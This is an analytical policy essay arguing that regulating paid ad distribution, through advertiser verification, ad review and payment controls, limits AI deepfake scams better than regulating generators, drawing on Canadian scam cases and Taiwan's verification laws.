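# Regulating paid distribution instead of generation to limit AI misuse

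## How paid messages reach people, and where they can be stopped

One way to limit the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is to regulate paid distribution, which is reach that someone buys through online ads, sponsored posts, hired accounts or bulk phone calls. This approach targets the point where somebody pays to put AI-generated content in front of an audience, whereas many proposals for curbing AI fakes start with the generator, the model or service that produces the text, image, audio or video. Organic reach is the audience that ordinary posts, shares and private messages get without anyone paying the platform.

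A control point is any step between a message's maker and its audience where a rule or a refusal can stop misuse. Generators are one control point, but an unreliable one, partly because anyone can download open-weight models and run them outside the developer's control. For every other control point, the practical question is whether it still works when content costs almost nothing to make.

### One ad, from maker to victim

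In the summer of 2025 Judy Skene, an 86-year-old woman in Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, saw a Facebook video ad in which an AI deepfake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, recommended a cryptocurrency investment platform. Foran (2026), in *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam*, reported that the ad promised Bank of Canada backing for a first investment of C$350. Skene clicked the link, signed up and paid. Then a caller told her the money had already tripled. Over the next few months she put in everything she had, including C$300,000 from a mortgage on her condominium, while a fake account showed her balance almost doubling. She lost C$900,000 in all, and the calls stopped after her last payment.

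The generator's part in this fraud was over before Skene saw anything. The remaining steps required other companies, one to sell the ad space and others to host the sign-up page, connect the calls and move the money.

In *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025) found more than 40 Facebook pages promoting fake investment platforms during Canada's federal election in spring 2025. They also found seven Carney deepfakes, typically styled as CBC or CTV news broadcasts. One page, Money Mindset, carried the public broadcaster's logo and ran five ads in French for one to four hours each. One of these ads, a Carney deepfake, cost about C$500 and was shown 5,000 to 6,000 times, or roughly nine cents a showing.

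### The companies in the chain

Four kinds of party take part in a paid message, and a rule's effect depends on which one it addresses. The sponsor is the person or organisation behind the message, who gains from it. An agency makes or places the ad for the sponsor. The platform sells the space. Payment firms move the money when the buyer pays the platform and, if the ad is a scam, again when the victim pays the fraudster.

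In the scam trade the agency is usually an affiliate marketer, a contractor who earns a commission on each customer delivered. A leak of 1.9 terabytes of files from two groups of call centres showed how this works. *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (Stocks, Mannering and colleagues, 2025) reported that the centres had talked at least 32,000 people into "investments" worth at least $275 million. Affiliates ran fake celebrity endorsements, collected contact details on a web page and passed them to the call centres, which paid for each lead who made a deposit.

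Qurium (2025), a Swedish digital-security non-profit, examined the marketing records of one of the two groups. That group paid affiliates at least $11 million in twelve months. About 7% of the people who signed up became paying victims. In the records Qurium published, a victim's first deposit of $250 triggered the payment to the affiliate. For a Canadian victim, the affiliate received $1,350, because the call centre expected to extract far more later. At the price of the Money Mindset ad, an affiliate on those terms would break even with one Canadian depositor in roughly 20,000 showings. This estimate is rough because the ad price and the affiliate terms come from different operations, but it explains why these buyers can afford to keep buying ads.

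The name a platform has on record may therefore be a contractor's, and the contractor may be hard to trace too. Qurium found that affiliates took most of their pay in cryptocurrency and used companies in Singapore, Hong Kong and Cyprus when they had to issue invoices. Each company in the chain can also shift responsibility to the next. GetLinked, whose software tracked which affiliate had delivered which victim, told Qurium that it had no obligation to know how customers used its product and that the social media platforms were responsible.

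### Buying an ad, step by step

To advertise on Facebook, a buyer first needs an account, meaning a page to advertise from and a profile to manage it. The platform can refuse buyers at this point, most firmly through advertiser verification, a check of the buyer's legal identity before it accepts any ads. Meta, which owns Facebook, verifies buyers who declare that their ads concern politics, elections or social issues. The fraudsters targeting Canadians mostly made no such declaration. Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025) had counted 83 fraudulent pages by the time they published *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, a week after their first report. Of the pages still online, three quarters had fewer than ten followers, and nearly 40% gave no location. None claimed to be in Canada, although all were advertising to Canadians.

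Next the buyer attaches a payment method. If it is a card, the charge can be declined by the bank that issued it or by the card network, a company such as Visa or Mastercard that sets the rules for card payments and links the banks. The platform can also reject a card whose holder does not match the account.

The buyer then uploads a video or image, some text and a link, and answers questions about them. If the buyer says the ad is political, it carries a disclaimer stating who paid for it. Some platforms and laws also require an AI label, a statement that AI made or altered the content. An agency can refuse to make or place the ad, and the platform can refuse to carry it, but much depends on the buyer's own answers. Lavigne and colleagues tested whether platforms need to rely on those answers. In under an hour they wrote a script that ran 90 screenshots of ads through a small AI model suitable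 for a laptop, and it recognised 94% of them as political. Nearly all the screenshots were of political ads, so the test gives little idea of how many ordinary ads such a check would wrongly flag across a whole platform. It does show that Meta chooses to rely on buyers' declarations.

The buyer also chooses an audience, by country, age or interests, or leaves the choice to the platform. Only the platform can intervene at this step, by limiting which groups an advertiser may target. Narrow targeting also helps fraudsters, because the people most likely to complain may never see the ad. Stocks and colleagues reported that Ben Fogle, a British television presenter whose face appeared in fake crypto endorsements, hired a legal team to find where they came from. The team could not find the ads at all, which Fogle attributed to targeting. Fraudsters do not need to know who is gullible. *The Patterns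 of Digital Deception* (2024) cites a 2018 Bloomberg investigation, based on interviews with scam advertisers, which found that Facebook tracked who clicked and who bought, then showed the ad to other people likely to buy.

Before an ad runs, it goes through ad review, where automated systems and people check it against the platform's rules. This is the most obvious place to refuse an ad, and fraudsters prepare for it. Lavigne and colleagues opened one advertised link through internet addresses in the United States, Mexico, Argentina, France, Croatia and Hong Kong, and each time got a harmless 2015 article about a musical performance. From a Canadian address, the same link led to a fake news story about a party leader. A reviewer outside Canada would have found nothing wrong. After Meta removed some deepfakes, the fraudsters ran them again, zoomed in or with bands added at the edges.

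Each time a user opens the app, ads that have passed review compete in an auction for the slot. Facebook scores each ad roughly as the buyer's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that this user will do what the buyer wants, plus a term for ad quality, and shows the ad with the highest score. A fake ad that draws many clicks can therefore win slots with a lower bid than a dull honest ad, unless the quality term counts against it. Only the platform can intervene at this step, and it could shut unverified buyers out of the auction or charge them more.

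Once an ad is being delivered, users can report it and the platform can pull it, but an ad that runs for an hour may finish before anyone acts. Lavigne and colleagues found that Meta had taken down 41% of the known pages on the morning of April 24 and 55% by the end of the day, with new pages appearing every morning. Outsiders can monitor ads through an ad library, a public, searchable record that usually gives the buyer, the dates and the estimated reach. Meta's library showed reach only for ads about politics or social issues, and it dropped other ads once Meta took them down.

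A click takes the user off the platform to a landing page. The web host, the domain registrar, and the networks that speed up delivery could each refuse service to that page. Of 14 domains that Lavigne and colleagues checked, 11 ran through one such network, Cloudflare. A takedown is only a minor setback for the fraudsters, because the fake articles used shared design templates that anyone running the scheme could copy to a new address.

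The last step is the victim's payment, which can be stopped by a bank, a card network, a cryptocurrency exchange or the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on a merchant's behalf. Qurium's *A journey into the Crypt of cloned media* traced crypto scams advertised on Facebook to three payment gateways, the services that collect money for online sellers. When a South African payment company stopped serving one of the platforms in the call-centre leak, the investigative newsroom amaBhungane called the loss an "existential threat" to the operation. The platform got around it by steering deposits into accounts that another company held at ordinary banks.

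### Four kinds of misuse

Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from the United Kingdom's communications regulator, sorts harmful deepfakes by whether they demean, defraud or disinform. The misuses that matter most for paid distribution span these categories.

Deceptive political ads show voters invented words or scenes, such as a confession the candidate never made. The line between these ads and fraud is blurry. Some of the Canadian investment ads showed party leaders under arrest or shot, but Lavigne and colleagues judged the motive to be mainly financial.

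Investment and impersonation scams use the face or voice of someone the victim trusts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) draws on FBI complaint data, in which crypto-investment fraud rose from about 42,000 complaints and $5.8 billion in losses in 2024 to about 62,000 complaints and $7.28 billion in 2025. The FBI associates this type of fraud with AI-made media but does not count how many victims saw a deepfake, so the figures don't show how much of the fraud involved AI.

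Nudify apps use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Their ads offer the generator itself to people who will misuse it, so refusing to sell the ads cuts off customers but leaves the tool working. Ofcom noted that people also find these services easily through search engines, which ad rules would not affect. It cited a campaign group's estimate that the most popular deepfake sites held 276,000 non-consensual videos, with 4.2 billion views.

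Covert influence campaigns spread political messages while hiding who is behind them, often a government. The operators of the Russian campaign Doppelganger cloned the websites of real newspapers. Qurium found scam affiliates doing the same, so a platform good at spotting cloned newspapers would hinder both scams and influence campaigns.

### The gatekeeper idea

Lawyers had a theory of such refusals well before online advertising existed. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses the term gatekeeper liability for the legal responsibility of private parties who can disrupt a wrong by withholding their cooperation, even though they are not the main people committing it or benefiting from it. Kraakman had in mind accountants and lawyers, whose services many corporate frauds need.

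Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the theory to the internet and set out Kraakman's four tests for when such a duty makes sense. One is that the misconduct is serious and workable penalties on the wrongdoers fail to deter it. Cross-border call centres, whose staff work under false names, fit that description well. Another is that private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observed that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. An ad platform does benefit, because it keeps what the fraudster pays for the ad, so it has less motive to refuse than an accountant does.

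The reliability test is harder to meet. Gatekeepers must be able and willing to stop the misconduct whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them. When a control fails this test, the usual reason is displacement, in which misuse moves to another country, platform or channel when one closes, as when the South African fraudsters switched to ordinary bank accounts. The remaining test is whether legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties, such as a small shop that waits a week for approval because fraudsters pose as small shops.

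How much work it takes to refuse a client depends on what the gatekeeper has to know. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, from bouncers, who turn away clients on simple grounds, and chaperones, who watch and steer a client over a long relationship. Zittrain thought online intermediaries were poorly suited to be chaperones, because they would have to judge the truth of everything that crosses their systems. A platform that rejects an unverified buyer is acting as a bouncer, but deciding whether an investment offer is honest takes something closer to a chaperone, and a self-service ad system has no long relationship with its customers.

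Regulating paid distribution also depends on having a company that can stop the message. Zittrain warned in 2006 that peer-to-peer file sharing was removing the internet's "natural points of control", because no central company remained for a court to hold responsible. Open-weight models and messages that spread privately without payment partly share this problem, but an ad purchase still goes through a company that takes the order and the money.

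Advertising and payment firms have already policed websites that sell counterfeit goods. *Chokepoints*, a thesis by the regulation scholar Natasha Tusikov, examines eight agreements from 2010 to 2013 in which companies including Google and PayPal adopted "voluntary best practices" to benefit rights holders, with governments playing a central part. In Live Encounters, Tusikov reported the rights holders' argument that PayPal can find sellers of fakes far more easily and cheaply than Gucci can. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a chapter by Tusikov, attributes the payment firms' power to their market share, because a site that loses Visa, MasterCard and PayPal struggles to replace them.

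Tusikov also warned that the firms' freedom to decide what counts as inappropriate could harm lawful sites, by accident or on purpose. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Rory Van Loo saw their power as a promising tool for regulators short of resources but feared that a badly designed scheme would create "unaccountable authority". An honest shop that loses its payment services by mistake has as much trouble replacing them as a counterfeiter does, and if the cut-off rests on a voluntary agreement instead of a statute, the shop may have no obvious place to appeal.

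## What free generation does to the cost of misuse

Refusing to sell distribution hurts a misuser most when distribution is the expensive part of the operation. In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in June 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accepted that AI had made disinformation much cheaper to produce. But they argued that getting it into people's feeds still cost far more, and that AI had not lowered that cost.

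One example is an AI image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which caused a brief panic and moved the stock market. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and the hoaxer could have used Photoshop or an old photograph of a bombing instead. The image spread because the hoaxer's Twitter account had a blue check, which made the account look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers reposted the image.

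### How the bottleneck argument has aged

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, reached a similar view by looking at audiences. A false story has no effect until somebody sees it, and attention is limited. The average internet user sees very little misinformation. The small group that consumes most of it seeks it out and can already find plenty, so a larger supply changes little. They too identified the cost of reaching people as a bottleneck. They added that nobody had yet shown that AI could make personalised messages more persuasive, and that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies.

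In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of hiring a voice actor or video editor to produce the same deception without AI, and the estimate never exceeded a few hundred dollars.

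The best-known of these cases was a robocall in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the street magician who made the audio spent 20 minutes and $1 on it. A human impersonator would have charged more, but the saving is trivial compared with the $6 million fine faced by the consultant who commissioned the call.

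However, the price of one fake, a few hundred dollars, shows only whether that deception needed AI. It is a poor guide to the cost of a campaign that runs thousands of versions. At $300 each, making 4,000 different videos without AI would cost $1.2 million. The estimates were also the authors' own, and the WIRED list probably missed cases, since a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries.

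By 2025 the claim about persuasion had weakened. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and still called attention the "main bottleneck". They cited field experiments in which campaign ads and canvassing barely moved voters. But other experiments had shown that conversations with chatbots could change people's opinions on many subjects, from conspiracy theories to vaccination. Simon and Altay accepted this but replied that researchers had paid the participants to talk to the chatbots. A real campaign would have to find its own audience, which at the time cost more per person than ordinary campaign methods.

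*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes this explanation. It argues that influencers and political consultants make their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit their legal and reputational risks, and that whether content catches on depends heavily on social context. If so, a rule that names the payer would restrain political advertisers more through their reputations than through their budgets. It would not restrain fraudsters in the same way, because those who use borrowed names have no reputation to protect.

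Kapoor and Narayanan did not apply the argument to all misuse. In 2023 they named two exceptions that do serious harm even at small scale: intimate images made without consent, and scams that use a cloned voice. In one such scam, an employee sent €220,000 abroad, believing the boss had authorised the transfer. In 2024 they set aside four deepfakes from financial scams because, they argued, scams work differently and a more sophisticated video could be more convincing. The argument applies only partly to scams that recruit victims through ads, because the scammers have to buy reach but also earn more from a better fake.

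### A scam campaign in one equation

A simple model shows how the two effects combine:

profit = N·c·v·R − N·P·(1 + A/S) − G

N is the number of impressions, or times the ad appears on somebody's screen. A share c of impressions leads to clicks, and a share v of the people who click lose R each to the scam. P is the price of one impression, and G is the cost of making the content. The fraudster can spend S through an account before the platform bans it, and a replacement costs A. Spending N·P on ads therefore uses up N·P/S accounts, which cost N·P·A/S to replace.

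As an illustration, suppose a fraudster buys a million impressions at one cent each, for $10,000. One impression in a hundred leads to a click, which gives 10,000 clicks, and one clicker in a thousand loses $2,000. The fraudster then takes $20,000 from ten victims. If each account lasts for $500 of ad spending, the campaign uses up 20 accounts. If the content is free, the campaign breaks even when each replacement account costs $500, because 20 accounts then add $10,000 to the $10,000 spent on impressions.

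If better content doubles v, the campaign defrauds 20 people of a total of $40,000, and the fraudster can pay up to $1,500 for each account. When content is free, the break-even replacement cost is S·(c·v·R/P − 1).

| Situation | Taken from victims | Break-even cost of a replacement account |
|---|---|---|
| Content costs $300 | $20,000 | $485 |
| Content is free | $20,000 | $500 |
| Free content, and v doubles | $40,000 | $1,500 |
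| Free content, and the platform bans accounts after $250 | $20,000 | $250 |
| Free content, and impressions cost two cents | $20,000 | $0 |

Cutting the cost of content from $300 to nothing lets the fraudster pay only $15 more per account, much as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. Content that fools more people makes a far bigger difference, and it also raises what the fraudster can bid for impressions. Even if the platform never banned anyone, the campaign could pay at most two cents an impression, and doubling v raises that limit to four cents. Free generation therefore leaves reach as the main expense, and if it also improves the content, the fraudster can pay more for reach and outbid honest advertisers. A platform can counter this by raising P, as Meta does with a surcharge on advertisers it suspects of fraud.

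The cost of content matters more in small campaigns. A trial run of 5,000 impressions costs $50 at these prices and brings in $100 on average. Paying $300 for a video would turn that profit into a $250 loss. With free content, a fraudster can run hundreds of such trials and spend more on the ads that draw the most clicks.

Real prices vary so much that the break-even figure could be many times higher, or below zero. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms*, filed in May 2026, Santa Clara County alleges that Meta shows people 15 billion scam ads a day and earns about $7 billion a year from them. At that price, roughly 0.13 cents an impression, the campaign above could afford about $7,300 for each replacement account. The Carney deepfake on the Money Mindset page cost about nine Canadian cents an impression. At that price the campaign would lose money from the start unless it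 took far more than $2,000 from each victim. The call centres in the leaked files did take that much more on average.

The cost of replacing an account on Facebook seems to be very low. A Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents, which Carrier Management carried in December 2025, found that a customer needed only a user account to buy most ads. Opening one takes an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate, and a banned advertiser could sign up again. One internal analysis from 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Meta replied that it routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they appear. Fast bans lower S, but if a new account costs almost nothing, A/S stays small unless the ban comes almost at once. For scammers who rent accounts, A is the rental fee. Santa Clara County alleges that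 some of Meta's approved business partners helped scammers rent "clean" accounts and move to another when Meta flagged one.

The model leaves out wages, money laundering and the risk of prison. It also treats c and v as constant, although a growing campaign tends to run out of receptive people.

### Whether AI-made ads win more clicks or sales

The break-even figure depends heavily on c and v, so it matters whether AI-made content raises them. The experiments all used lawful advertising, where the closest equivalent to v is the share of clickers who buy.

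Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, studied Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites. In July 2023 Taboola gave its English-language advertisers a free tool that generates images and captions. Advertisers choose when to use the tool, so comparing all AI ads with all other ads could mislead. The researchers therefore looked for groups of ads that one advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign and landing page, some with AI images and some without. They found 1,186 such groups, containing 4,633 ads.

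In the raw totals, people clicked on 0.76% of the AI images shown and 0.65% of the human-made ones, but the difference disappeared within the matched groups. AI images that looked human-made to raters did get more clicks than human-made images. Among ads aimed at purchases, the researchers found no significant effect on the share of clickers who bought. Smaller and less experienced advertisers gained more from the tool than large ones, which would suit a fraudster starting again with a new account.

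Taboola's tool ran on 2022-era image software, and newer models make better pictures. In a later presentation of the same research, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) regenerated images with newer models and found that the images still varied in how artificial they looked.

Two other tests gave AI a clearer lead in clicks. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company, in which Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura used a system that learned which AI images performed well. Its images had a click rate of 0.98%, against 0.65% for a professional designer's. Eighteen months later, without retraining, the system's images got 3.38%, against 3.24% for the company's current human-made campaign, so its lead had shrunk from about 50% to about 4%.

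The other test ran on Google's display network, which places banner ads across websites and apps. Ads made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, while AI edits to human ads brought no significant gain, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*. A 19% gain in c would lift the break-even figure in the example from $500 to $690. The study also labelled some ads as AI-made, and these drew about 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled human ads, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If a platform could force such a label onto the scam ad, that drop would cut the break-even figure from $500 to $185. But a fraudster will not add the label voluntarily, so a rule that relies on self-declaration mostly hurts honest advertisers.

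Later evidence has weakened the 2023 doubts about personalisation more than the others. Anuj Kapoor and Madhav Kumar (2025), in *Generative AI and Personalized Video Advertisements*, ran a randomised experiment on WhatsApp with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products. Some customers received a video in which an AI avatar spoke a script written for them, and the others received either a personalised image or a generic video. The personalised video raised click rates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Zaino, in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, puts the number of customers at more than 21,000 and notes that each saw only one message, so the novelty of the avatar may explain some of the effect. The retailer also knew its customers' past purchases, which a fraudster advertising to strangers would not know.

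AI's effect on the number of ads is easier to establish. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had 2,234 people make ads for a think tank's report, each working with either another person or an AI agent. Those working with AI made 50% more ads per person. The researchers then ran the ads on X, where they were shown about 4.9 million times. Ads made with AI did about as well overall as ads made by two people.

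Sales are harder to increase than clicks. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments that a large cross-border online retailer ran in 2023 and 2024. In the two advertising experiments, AI-written marketing messages and Google ad titles had no detectable effect on sales. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by up to 16.3%, though the comparison group had no live help. Newer, less active customers responded most to the AI tools.

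That result suggests that a scam would gain more from using AI after the click, where investment fraudsters now use human callers. A chatbot could let a gang talk to more victims at once, though whether it would fool a larger share of them is unknown. None of these trials found that AI came close to doubling the share of clickers who pay, so the $1,500 in the example is an assumption. The trials also provide little evidence about deepfakes of trusted people, because none measured the effect of a fake endorsement from someone like a prime minister, which an honest seller can't use.

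### Controls that count payers and controls that count ads

Ad platforms now offer advertisers AI tools for generating ads along with the ad space. Taboola did so in 2023, and Meta's Advantage+ creative tools produce new text and images for an ad in a few clicks. In its complaint, Santa Clara County quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the prospect of "like, 4,000 different versions" of an ad. A Reuters reporter who tried the tools on his own ad judged the AI versions more misleading than his drafts and declined to post them. Because one company supplies both the generator and the ad distribution, it could withhold both from a buyer it does not trust.

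Free generation adds much more work to some controls than to others. Suppose the illustrative campaign, which spends $10,000 through 20 accounts, runs 4,000 versions of its ad. Identity or payment card checks would cover 20 payers, while ad review and AI labels would have to cover 4,000 ads. The next month the fraudster can make 40,000 versions at no extra cost, but the same budget still goes through 20 accounts. Reuters reported that a company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. At $20 each, checking all 20 would cost $400, however many ads they ran.

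Software can do most of the reviewing, so checking the extra items need not be expensive. Errors are the bigger problem. If review caught each version independently with 99% probability, about 40 of the 4,000 would get through, and about 400 of the 40,000. Real variants resemble one another, so a filter that recognises one will often catch the rest. But the fraudster can see which versions pass and make more like them. AI labels are even weaker when they rely on the buyer's own declaration, because the buyer can repeat a false one any number of times for free.

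In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that AI would help email phishing much, because filters already check who sent a message and what link or attachment it carries, and rewording the message changes neither. Ad platforms can similarly group ads by the account that pays for them, the page they link to or the bank account that collects the money. A fraudster can replace all of these, but replacing each one takes more effort than generating another image.

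Controls on payers are also weak if an account costs almost nothing to replace, because one person can then pay through many accounts nearly as easily as they can make many ads. An identity check therefore helps only as far as it raises A, and AI could lower A again by producing passable identity documents. Identity checks also do nothing about posts that spread without payment, and much of their cost falls on the platform and on honest advertisers. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, or 1.2% of its 2024 revenue, and its staff warned that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to another 4.8%.

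## Checking who the advertiser is

How much an identity check adds to the cost of replacing a banned account depends on which documents the platform requires, how it verifies them, and whether the person who passes the check is also the person paying for the ads.

### What the platform asks for

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has detailed rules on how ad platforms must verify buyers, the *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容*. A person must first send a copy of an identity card, passport or driving licence, and a company its registration certificate. Anyone can send a copy of somebody else's papers, so the platform must add a second test. It can ask for a digital signature, compare the buyer's details with a bank account, send a one-time code, or hold a live video call in which the buyer shows the document and answers random questions. An agency must show its own papers and proof that the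 client authorised it. Buyers can also turn up in person with the originals.

The platform has to check both the party that places the ad and the party that pays for it. According to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, both names must normally appear with the ad, though one is enough if the platform has verified both parties and judged them low-risk. The ministry's list of documents includes no proof of a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, so a fraudster could use a shell company.

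India has a similar rule for investment ads. Meta's *Verification and transparency requirements for advertisers targeting users in India* (2025) requires buyers to provide their registration with the country's securities regulator and name the ad's beneficiary and payer. Meta displays the verified details on the ad. Buyers who are exempt from registration can verify their identity or business instead.

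A single check also becomes unreliable over time, because accounts change hands. In 2026 Meta added another check in Taiwan for ad accounts it considers high-risk. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Google limits how widely new accounts can advertise so that a fraudster cannot open one and flood the network with ads. In the equation for a scam campaign, document checks raise A, the price of a new account, and Google's limit lowers S, the amount each account can spend.

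### From political ads to all ads

Facebook's first large identity check on advertisers covered only political ads. During the 2016 US election, Russian buyers had posed as American activists, and some had paid in roubles. From 2018, Facebook asked buyers of US political ads for a valid identity document and a confirmed US address, and showed users the advertiser's name and location. Rob Leathern, who ran the project, told Reuters he had expected the company to extend verification much further, according to the investigation in Carrier Management.

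In 2020 Google announced that it would gradually extend verification to all advertisers, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024 and about 70% by late 2025. Meta (2026) promised to raise that share to 90% by the end of 2026, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop".

Measuring verification by share of revenue can overstate how many advertisers are checked, because a few large advertisers can account for much of the revenue while many small accounts go unchecked. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) quotes Sezen Yeşil, Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, as saying in November 2026 that half of the company's advertisers were verified, though the figure may cover only that region. The $7 billion a year that Meta allegedly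 earns from scam ads is about 4% of its 2024 revenue, so all of it could fit inside the unverified 10% of revenue. Whether it does depends on how well Meta identifies low-risk businesses.

### Taiwan's two laws

Taiwan is the main natural experiment because it tightened its rules twice while most of Meta's other markets did not change theirs. In May 2023 the financial regulator proposed requiring companies and individuals to use their real names when advertising investments online, and making platforms liable when fraudulent ads caused losses (Taipei Times, 2023). That year Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products.

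The penalties were modest. According to Chung and Chung's *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*, a platform that left a suspect investment ad up for more than 24 hours after a police notice faced a fine of NT$120,000 (about US$4,000). Regulators granted Meta's request for more time to comply, but it did not satisfy them in the following months.

The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024 went further by requiring the largest platforms, including Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok, to verify every advertiser from 1 January 2025, whatever the ad was selling. A platform that ignores an official notice about a scam ad can owe victims compensation jointly with the fraudster. Fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about US$345,000), and the ministry has imposed them per ad.

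Meta's staff wrote that regulators in Taiwan had threatened to fine the company $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits there, so leaving the market would cost less than disobeying. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

Other figures in the documents show why the threat worked. Staff estimated that 18% of Meta's ad revenue in Taiwan, about $342 million a year, came from ads that broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. Total ad revenue there was therefore about $1.9 billion a year, which about 10,600 fines of $180,000 would have equaled. At the 2024 peak, the ministry's scanner found more than 77,000 high-risk investment ads a week across the ad platforms.

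The actual fines were much smaller. In June 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$15 million over 23 cases in which Facebook had not properly disclosed who was behind an ad (Taipei Times, 2025). That is about $22,000 a case, an eighth of what Meta's staff had expected. Taiwan's fines on Meta for all of 2025 came to about $590,000, less than 0.2% of the $342 million. Meta had complied because of the threat of larger fines, and a platform that knows how small the actual fines were might be slower to comply.

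### Why one figure is 96% and the other 29%

The ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating someone by 94%. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore measured something different, the immediate effect of verification, and found that it cut scam ads by up to 29%, so both results can be right.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) compares June 2026 with the worst weeks of 2024. Detected investment ads fell from 77,484 a week to about 388, and impersonation ads from 38,139 to about 670. Because the baseline is a peak, the counts would probably have fallen somewhat without any new rule. Meta instead compared scam ads shortly before and after one change.

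Taiwan also did much more than verify buyers. The ministry scans ads with its own AI system, platforms must remove reported ads within 24 hours, and a public website had collected 1.1 million reports by July 2026, about half of which officials confirmed as fraud. In June 2025, Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry credited its AI scanning with cutting fake celebrity ads from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000. That period began seven months before the duty to verify all advertisers took effect. If verification removed 29% of scam ads, the other measures would have had to remove about 94% of the rest for the total to fall by 96%.

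Third, the two sides count different ads. The ministry's figures cover only the investment and impersonation ads that its scanner recognises, so a fraudster who switches to fake shopping offers is no longer counted. Meta's 29% figure covered scam ads in general.

Meta's removals suggest that fraudsters kept trying. Meta took down 7.8 million scam ads aimed at Taiwan between March 2024 and December 2025, or about 350,000 a month, according to mashdigi's *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan*, whose headline mistranslates the number. King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026) puts the total for January to mid-July 2026 at more than 3.1 million, or about 480,000 a month. The rise is consistent with new ads costing nothing to make, but removals also go up when Meta gets better at catching ads, so it does not mean that more scams reached users.

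Over the same months of 2026, Meta disabled more than 40,000 ad accounts in Taiwan, about 200 a day. Some may never have passed a check, but accounts were evidently still cheap enough for advertisers to lose in large numbers, even though verification is compulsory there.

Losses matter more than ad counts, and Taiwan's losses from telephone and online fraud were 71% lower in July 2026 than in August 2024. Police recorded 43% fewer cases. Arrests, bank controls and public warnings may all have contributed. Other indicators look worse. Reports of scam ads that the financial regulator gathers with Meta and Google rose 7.1% in the first five months of 2025 from a year earlier, according to 陳 (2025) on the financial news site cnyes, though more vigilant users could also explain the rise. Losses from scams that use online posts and one-page shopping sites rose by 733% in the police figures of August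 2026, as fraudsters turned to offering cheap goods on Meta's Threads and in other posts that need no ad account.

### Where the blocked ads went

Some of the ads that Taiwan kept out ran in other countries instead. A Facebook advertiser can target several countries with one campaign and let Meta's system divide the budget among them. When the system cannot show an unverified advertiser's ad in Taiwan, it shows the ad more often in the other countries. Meta's staff measured this in experiments, and a March 2025 document said that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would be too.

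Suppose a fraudster has $10,000 to spend on users in Taiwan and three other countries. If the fraudster can no longer advertise in Taiwan, the same money still buys a million impressions in the other three at a cent each, and still finds ten victims if people there are as likely as people in Taiwan to fall for the scam. The published documents report that Meta recouped much of its lost revenue from ads that moved to other countries, but they don't give the share of scam ads that moved. The 29% fall therefore applies only to the countries that require verification, and the worldwide fall must be smaller.

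Meta's staff concluded that the company would move scams to other countries unless it enforced verification globally. This is a reason for more countries to require verification, since each one that does leaves scammers fewer places to spend their ad budgets. According to a briefing note for Mark Zuckerberg, regulators in the countries receiving the extra scams were likely to crack down too.

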